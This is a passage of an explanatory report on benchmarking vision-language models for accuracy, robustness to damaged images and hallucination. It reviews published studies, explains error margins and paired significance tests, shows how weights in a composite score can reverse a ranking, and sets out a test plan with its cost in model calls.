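This finding may also not carry over to damaged images. Replacing spaces with tabs leaves all the words in place, whereas blur can remove detail that the model needs. The prompt changes had similarly small effects, none explaining more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores on any dataset. The effects of image changes vary much more, as the contrast between upsampling and JPEG compression showed. The researchers warn that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or to changes that alter the meaning.

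### An early comparison of nine VLMs

*ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested nine VLMs of that year, including LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, on MMBench accuracy, hallucination resistance (using POPE), robustness, calibration and other abilities. It reports that hallucination resistance correlated strongly with MMBench accuracy, while calibration was independent of the other properties.

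Across nine models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.87 between MMBench and average accuracy on POPE. The 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.97, so some positive relationship is likely. But the four models with the lowest MMBench scores answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question and scored close to 50%. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.66, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.98.

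Poor handling of short-answer formats could therefore explain much of the result. Shi and colleagues found that LLaVA preferred option D to option C on MMBench, and that Kosmos-2 struggled to understand what the lettered options meant. They attribute the preference for certain letters to hallucination. More likely, a model that tends to choose D also tends to choose "yes", and neither habit is good evidence of what it detects in the picture. A free-form test of each property would have helped separate these explanations.

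The evidence that calibration is independent is also weak. Its correlation with MMBench accuracy is 0.23 in the published scores, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.77. The scores cover nine models, which is too few to distinguish independence from a fairly strong relationship.

The correlation between robustness and accuracy depends on one model. Shi and colleagues measured robustness as the share of above-chance accuracy a model kept when its inputs were changed. Across all nine models, this share has a correlation of 0.64 with MMBench accuracy. Without Kosmos-2, whose robustness result they call meaningless because it was close to random guessing, the correlation is only 0.15. Shikra was second best on both MMBench and POPE but kept the smallest share among the remaining eight models, at 47%. The test changed both images and text, and most of the harm came from the text, so it provides little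 evidence about robustness to damaged images.

### What a much larger set of image classifiers shows

Research on image classifiers avoids the problem of small samples. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 models on nine dimensions, all using ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

- accuracy
- robustness to adversarial attacks, to corruptions, and to unfamiliar kinds of image such as sketches
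- calibration error
- class balance, meaning how evenly a model performs across classes
- object focus, meaning reliance on the object and not the background
- shape bias, meaning reliance on shape and not texture
- number of parameters

They divided each of the three robustness scores by clean accuracy, so these scores are forms of retention.

Most of the dimensions improved together. More accurate models tended to have better class balance, object focus and robustness to both unfamiliar images and adversarial attacks. Calibration was an exception, with few significant correlations. This broadly supports the idea that general competence improves other properties too.

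Across all models, however, robustness to attacks had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to unfamiliar images, so the three did not behave like one property. The correlations were positive among transformers. They were negative among convolutional networks, an older design, but only in those trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. Pooling different kinds of models can therefore hide a correlation, while pooling datasets can create one.

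Models with the same accuracy could also differ in robustness. In a comparison of convolutional networks and transformers with similar numbers of parameters, both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy. Under corruption, the convolutional networks kept 62% of that accuracy and the transformers kept 69%.

Hesse and colleagues also show that testing only a few related models can mislead researchers. An earlier study had found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues found the same when they compared similar networks, with calibration error falling from 0.27 to 0.09. But across a more varied set of 11 architectures, average error rose slightly, an increase that could be due to chance.

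The study doesn't show how accuracy relates to hallucination, because none of its nine dimensions measures hallucination. A classifier that must choose one of 1,000 labels also can't abstain. The study included models such as CLIP but not VLMs that generate answers.

### Training that raised several scores together

Training evidence can say more about causes, provided that researchers compare the new method with ordinary training. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that training for robustness also reduced hallucination and improved general performance. The method sets an image-editing model against a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for three rounds:

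1. The editing model changes a picture without greatly altering the objects in the question. It earns a full reward if the VLM then gets the answer wrong twice.
2. The researchers keep the edited pictures that the VLM answers correctly in three to seven out of ten attempts, so that the training examples are neither too easy nor too hard.
3. The VLM trains on those pictures and earns a reward for correct answers, with a small bonus for using the right format.

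They also trained a copy of the VLM on unedited pictures. The last column shows how much of the full gain that copy achieved.

| Test | Original | Trained on clean pictures | Full method | Share of the gain from clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VStar (spatial detail) | 71.01 | 74.79 | 80.25 | 41% |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution detail) | 64.12 | 71.75 | 72.38 | 92% |
| POPE (F1) | 77.12 | 79.75 | 80.00 | 91% |
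| HallusionBench | 67.51 | 67.93 | 69.19 | 25% |
| MMMU | 20.67 | 21.33 | 25.33 | 14% |

The POPE score rose by 2.88 points, but training on clean pictures alone raised it by 2.63. The edited pictures therefore added only 0.25 points, which is weak evidence that robustness training reduces hallucination. The gain on HallusionBench, a test of false answers about figures and visual illusions, depended more on the edited pictures, but it was only 1.68 points.

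The gain on MMMU is also uncertain. The scores correspond to 31 and 38 correct answers out of 150, a difference of seven questions. The original score is close to what guessing would give, which suggests trouble with the answer format. Since the training rewarded correct formatting, the VLM may only have become better at giving answers that the grader could read.

VStar and HRBench are used as robustness tests, but they measure accuracy on detailed, unaltered pictures. The researchers did not report accuracy on the same pictures before and after damage. Their results therefore show that training can raise several kinds of accuracy and scores on hallucination tests together, which is consistent with a common cause, but not whether the VLM's ability to keep its correct answers on damaged pictures also improved. The POPE score could also have risen partly because the VLM changed how readily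 it says "yes".

In the study by Sarker and colleagues, training greatly reduced false claims with little effect on general accuracy. This is closer to what we would expect if the scores measured different properties, but the training targeted hallucination directly.

### Training that traded accuracy for robustness

Adversarial training of vision encoders has moved two scores in opposite directions. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with versions that other researchers had trained on attacked images. The attacks change each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255, a difference people can barely see. The table shows average accuracy over 16 classification datasets.

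| Model | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| TGA | 56.3% | 50.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

TeCoA, TGA and FARE all lost at least 13 points of clean accuracy but resisted the attack far better. This rules out the simplest form of the competence view, in which every kind of robustness follows from clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared 11 image classifier architectures. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74% but raised the share of accuracy that models kept under attack from 12% to 52%. The share kept under ordinary corruption changed little, from 66% to 62%, so the training improved one kind of robustness without clearly improving another.

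To find where the trade-off arises, Nie and colleagues replaced CLIP's layers one at a time with those of FARE. On one dataset, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the next component, the first attention block, raised it to 80.7%, close to the maximum. Replacing deeper layers added little robustness and, on images unlike FARE's training data, reduced both clean accuracy and robustness.

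Their method, R-Adapt, therefore keeps CLIP's original weights and changes only the first steps of processing a picture. It smooths the picture slightly to remove fine noise and then replaces most or all of the first attention block's output with a fixed pattern. In the simplest version, that pattern is the block's output for a blank white image. R-Adapt+, the version in the table, also adjusts the pattern using 2,000 attacked pictures.

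R-Adapt+ lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy on average, so most of the earlier loss came from how researchers had trained the encoders and was avoidable. Some losses were larger, including about 9 points on photographs of food and on satellite images. Its advantage in robustness is less certain than its advantage in clean accuracy. A simpler attack reduced R-Adapt+ to 53.5%, compared with 53.7% for FARE. Because a model is only as robust as its result under the most damaging attack, the two are roughly equal.

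This is some of the best evidence about causes because it comes from changing particular parts of the network and measuring the result. It suggests that resistance to attacks depends mainly on the early layers, while much of CLIP's general ability lies in the deeper ones. The two can therefore change separately even within one encoder. But the main results concern deliberate attacks on classification, not natural blur or noise, and include no hallucination benchmark.

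Nie and colleagues also applied R-Adapt+ to LLaVA and attacked pictures so that it would misidentify an object. Under attack, LLaVA correctly answered 79.4% of questions about the original object with the strongest training setting, compared with 22.6% without the defence. The defence lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 100% to 98.3%. Every wrong answer in this test is also a false claim about the picture, so the gain under attack could count as robustness or as hallucination resistance.

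### A training experiment that could separate the properties

A better experiment would give several copies of the same VLM the same amount of training, each on different data. One copy would see ordinary questions with clean pictures. Another would see the same questions with damaged pictures that people can still read. A third would see the clean questions mixed with questions that have false premises or lack the evidence needed to answer them, where the right response is to reject the premise or abstain. The researchers would then measure all three properties in each copy, using at least two tests of different formats for each property.

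The clean copy shows how much extra training helps by itself. This same comparison changed the meaning of the POPE result. If the copy trained on damaged pictures improved more than the clean copy on both robustness tests but not on either hallucination test, robustness and hallucination resistance would be at least partly separate. If it also made fewer false claims while reporting just as many real objects, that would favour a common cause. The third copy would show whether a VLM can learn to abstain without becoming more robust, and whether learning to abstain makes it refuse questions it used to answer correctly.

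The researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and with VLMs from at least two unrelated families. A difference of one or two points from a single training run could easily be chance, and even a clear result might depend on one family's encoder.

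## Reporting the results and comparing models

Measuring the three properties separately helps a buyer only if the published results report them separately. The results also need sample sizes and margins of error, because without them the buyer can't tell which differences between models are real.

### A results table for one model

The table gives invented results for one model. It shows three of the 16 tested conditions (eight image changes at two strengths) and the worst one. A full table would list all 16. The margin is half the width of a 95% interval.

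| Test | Measure | Questions | Result | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | Correct | 1,000 | 85% | ±2.2 |
| No image | Correct | 1,000 | 35% | ±3.0 |
| JPEG compression | Correct | 1,000 | 84% | ±2.3 |
| Low light | Correct | 1,000 | 82% | ±2.4 |
| Motion blur | Correct | 1,000 | 80% | ±2.5 |
| Worst of 16 conditions, on fresh questions | Correct | 500 | 71% | ±4.0 |
| Intact image, object present | Reports the object | 500 | 91% | ±2.5 |
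| Intact image, object absent | False claim | 500 | 8% | ±2.4 |
| Evidence missing | False claim | 400 | 55% | ±4.9 |
| Evidence missing | Abstains | 400 | 45% | ±4.9 |
| Similar damage, evidence still readable | Abstains | 400 | 12% | ±3.2 |

This model does well on clean and damaged images, but it makes up an answer to more than half of the questions whose evidence is missing. It abstains far more often on those questions than on readable ones, so damage alone does not explain its abstentions.

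For a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error (the margin divided by 1.96) with every score. The formula fails when a result is 0% or 100%, because it gives a margin of zero. If a model makes no false claims in 500 questions, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 0.6%.

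The designer should repeat every test, including the one without images, for each new model version. The Decoder reports that newer versions of some models described missing images more often than older ones did.

### What to fix and disclose

The settings should stay the same for every model and condition, except for any setting the test compares. The report should also state the settings used.

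| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | A provider can change a model after launch |
| Full prompt, including any permission to abstain | A short instruction can greatly change how often a model abstains |
| Image resolution and preprocessing | Shrinking an image can hide added noise or erase small print |
| Reasoning setting, randomness and output limit | Reasoning can change accuracy, and a low limit cuts off answers |
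| Answer extractor or judge, with its version | Different graders can score the same reply differently |
| Tools | A model that can run image-editing code may undo a rotation or enlarge small text |
| Refusals, timeouts and empty replies | They can look like wrong answers |

The reasoning setting alone can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when answering directly and 42.0% when told to think step by step. The separate Thinking version scored 50.0%.

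Evaluators who use the same software still need to disclose their settings. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit for running VLM benchmarks that lets model developers supply their own prompts for particular benchmarks. The toolkit also has an optional "circular" mode, which asks a multiple-choice question once for each rotation of its options and gives credit only if every answer is right. A model that guesses independently each time then gets credit for a four-option question with probability 1/256 instead of 1/4, so circular and ordinary scores are not comparable.

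The designer should also define every rate. Saxena and colleagues give two figures, 11.7% and 10.6%, for how often mild glass blur turned Qwen3-VL-8B's correct MMBench answers wrong. The difference is about what we would expect if they divided by the questions the model originally got right for the first figure and by all the questions for the second.

Published scores also need a record of corrections. The dated change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction to the model's MMMU-Pro score from 70.7% to 70.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones tested at launch.

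### How much of a drop is luck

Suppose a model answers 869 questions, as many as Saxena and colleagues sampled from MMBench, before and after a blur. The blur turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 5 points. If $\ell$ is the share lost and $g$ the share gained, the standard error of the drop is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\ell+g-(\ell-g)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.0025}{869}}\approx0.013$$

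or 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points.

This calculation is paired because it compares two answers to the same question. If accuracy fell from 88% to 83% and the designer treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and reducing it to 1.3 would take about 1,450 questions per condition. Pairing helps because a question that is easy with a clean image is usually easy with a blurred one too.

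The matching significance test, McNemar's test, uses only the answers that changed. If the blur had no average effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. Here about 87 answers became wrong and 43 became right. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. If only ten answers had changed, eight of them for the worse, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 11%.

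Saxena and colleagues report their accuracy drops without intervals, but their figures allow the same calculation. Mild glass blur turned 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench from right to wrong and lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points, so about 2.4% changed from wrong to right. The interval for the drop is 5.9 to 10.5 points, so the loss is clearly real. Across all mild changes, an average of 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Saxena and colleagues call a change benign if it lowers accuracy by no more than one point, so chance partly determines which changes count as benign.

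Comparing the robustness of two models is harder because both drops are uncertain. If one model loses 5 points and another loses 8, each with an independent standard error of 1.3, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 and could easily be due to chance. The designer should therefore compare the changes question by question where possible.

Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard may not be statistically significant. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64% and Claude Opus 5 second at 89.88% on 1 September 2026. Both scores are consistent with a test of 1,730 questions, on which the models would have made 162 and 175 errors. A paired test would find the gap significant only if both models got at least 147 of the same questions wrong. Publishing each model's result on every question would let readers check this.

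### Several questions about one image

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If a benchmark asks eight questions about one photograph, a model that misreads the scene may get several of them wrong together. With $m$ questions per image and a correlation $\rho$ between results for the same image, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

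With eight questions per image and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by 55%. The 5-point drop above would then have a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from about 1 to 9 points.

When Miller grouped the questions in two reading tests by passage, the standard error tripled on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but grew by only about 10% on RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

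A model's answers on damaged versions of the same image are not independent, because it usually gives the same answer in most conditions. Running 869 questions under 133 conditions gives 115,577 answers, but at 85% accuracy the standard error of average accuracy is much closer to the 1.2 points of a single run of the 869 questions than to the roughly 0.1 points expected if all the answers were independent.

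A simple remedy is to repeatedly draw whole images at random, with replacement, keeping each image's questions and damaged versions together. The designer recomputes the scores for each sample and uses their spread to set the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons that also corrects for making many comparisons.

### Why the largest measured drop is too large

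Suppose 133 image changes each lower a model's true accuracy by exactly 5 points, and each drop is measured independently with a standard error of 1.3 points. The largest measured drop would average about 8.4 points, because picking the largest result favours conditions in which the model was unlucky. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the drops are calculated from the same clean answers, so their errors are partly correlated.

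Luck also has less influence on the maximum drop when a few drops are much larger than the rest. Qwen3-VL-4B's MMBench score fell 26.3 points under severe upsampling and 25.8 under severe elastic distortion, and no other condition lowered it by more than 13.1. The test can't establish which of the two was worse, but a loss of about 26 points is real. On MMMU-Pro, the model's three largest drops were 7.4, 7.4 and 6.5 points, so luck had more influence on the maximum.

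Rerunning the worst condition on fresh questions removes this bias. Saxena and colleagues used 869 of the 4,329 questions in their MMBench set, which leaves 3,460 for a second measurement. The new result is a fair estimate for the chosen condition, though another condition may actually be slightly worse.

Significance tests need similar care. If none of 133 changes had any effect, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level.

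### What a composite score hides

Many leaderboards combine several scores into one. In this invented example, the choice of weights reverses the ranking.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Hallucination resistance | Equal weights | 80% accuracy, 10% each for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70.0 | 84.0 |
| Model K | 85 | 75 | 70 | 76.7 | 82.5 |

Model J scores 5 points higher than Model K on both accuracy and robustness but 30 points lower on hallucination resistance. Model K therefore has the higher weighted average whenever hallucination resistance gets more than a seventh of the weight. An average alone doesn't show these differences, and a model that scored 70 on all three measures would have the same equal-weight average as Model J.

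A combined score with equal weights isn't neutral. If accuracy and robustness largely reflect the same competence, the combined score counts it twice. Scores that vary more between models also have more influence on the ranking, even when the weights are equal.

The main OpenVLM Leaderboard, run by Duan and colleagues, averages eight benchmarks, including HallusionBench. Hallucination therefore has an eighth of the weight, slightly less than Model K would need to win. In the September 2025 ranking, CongRong-v2.0 had the second-highest average but ranked sixth on HallusionBench among the top ten models. InternVL3-78B had a higher average than the much smaller BlueLM-2.6-3B, 79.1 against 78.4, but scored 4 points lower on HallusionBench.

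### Averages, thresholds and weights for one use

Averaging the scores is practical because a buyer usually has to pick one model and may have to justify the choice to people who won't read a long table. If the weights are fixed in advance, the average gives a clear ranking that nobody can adjust later to favour a preferred supplier. An average makes sense when a gain on one score compensates for a loss on another.

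A hospital may decide that no gain in accuracy makes up for a model reporting findings that aren't in the scan. It could require a hallucination resistance of at least 60 and rank the models that pass by accuracy. This would exclude Model J, which scores below 60. The weakness of a threshold is that a model at 61 passes and one at 59 fails, even if the test is too small to show a real difference between them.

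A buyer who sets a threshold can ask for evidence that a model's true score is above it. If the threshold is 60%, a model has to score about 64% on 400 independent questions to show this with 95% confidence. On 1,600 questions, 62% is enough. If an AI judge grades the replies, the calculation also has to allow for the judge's errors.

Weights for a particular application depend on how often each situation occurs and how much a mistake costs. Suppose an office processes 1,000 invoices: 900 are clear, 80 are damaged but readable, and 20 have an unreadable total. If each of the three scores is the percentage of invoices a model handles correctly in that situation, Model J makes 49 fewer errors than Model K on the 980 readable invoices but invents 6 more totals. Model K is the better choice only if an invented total costs more than about eight ordinary errors. If 820 invoices were clear and 100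 had unreadable totals, Model K would be better if an invented total cost more than 1.5 ordinary errors. This method suits the decision best, but the buyer needs data on both frequencies and costs.

A buyer who needs one ranking can combine these methods by setting thresholds for unacceptable failures, then ranking the remaining models with weights based on the intended use. The buyer should choose the thresholds and weights before seeing the results, and report how far the weights could change before a different model ranked first, so that other readers can see whether the ranking holds for them.

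### A test plan

The plan below would produce the results table at the start of this section, along with a check of free descriptions.

| Part of the test | Calls per model |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with clean images, run twice | 2,000 |
| The same questions without images, run twice | 2,000 |
| The same questions under eight changes at two strengths | 16,000 |
| The worst condition again, using clean and changed versions of 500 fresh images | 1,000 |
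| 500 questions about present objects and 500 about absent ones | 1,000 |
| Descriptions of 200 intact images at two lengths | 400 |
| 400 questions with an intact image, readable damage and the evidence removed | 1,200 |
| Total | 23,600 |

By comparison, 135 runs over the 1,401 questions that Saxena and colleagues sampled would take about 189,000 calls per model. Grading the descriptions and the replies about missing evidence could require as many as 1,600 additional calls to a judge model.

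People also have to check the images. If three people answer 50 questions at the stronger level of each of the eight changes, they give 1,200 answers. If they also check all 800 altered images in the missing-evidence test, they give another 2,400. At 20 seconds per answer, the check takes 20 hours in total, and the designer needs to do it only once for all models.

On a small budget, the designer should first cut the number of full runs on damaged images. The designer can screen all 16 conditions on 300 questions and run the other 700 only for the four most harmful. This takes 7,600 calls instead of 17,000, and the 700 questions also replace the separate test on fresh images because they weren't used to choose the conditions. The designer should next drop the second run of the clean and no-image questions, which brings the total to 12,200 calls.

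Adding new questions is usually a more efficient use of model calls than repeating existing ones. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Detecting a 2-point drop four times out of five would take about 2,900 questions if 15% of answers switch between right and wrong.

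The smallest useful version needs about 4,000 calls. It has 500 questions, each run with a clean image, without an image and under each of four changes, plus 400 questions about objects and 200 questions run in all three versions of the missing-evidence test. A 5-point drop like the one above would then have a margin of ±3.4 points instead of ±2.4. Even this version should keep the human checks, because without them nobody knows which responses are correct.

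### What developers and evaluation suites report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses some of the same words for different properties. Under "Vision", it reports whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Under "Robustness", it reports resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. These safety results don't show whether the model can still read a blurred invoice. OpenAI reports 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and notes that a decline in one category of image requests is not statistically significant.

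Anthropic's MMMU-Pro score for Claude Opus 4.6 measures clean accuracy. In the summary of its alignment assessment for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but the summary doesn't mention images, so a buyer can't assume that the improvement extends to them.

MMMU-Pro is becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left the benchmark out because it couldn't rule out contamination. Vals AI, which lists models' accuracy, cost and response time, no longer runs MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have reached a ceiling.

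The OpenVLM Leaderboard covers clean accuracy and hallucination, but none of its eight benchmarks is a corruption test. Duan and colleagues also run a private suite to avoid contamination. It has separate scores for general perception, spatial understanding, infographics, reasoning and creative tasks, but none for robustness or hallucination. Adding a benchmark to their toolkit usually takes only one new data file, so a designer could add blurred copies of an existing test with little programming.
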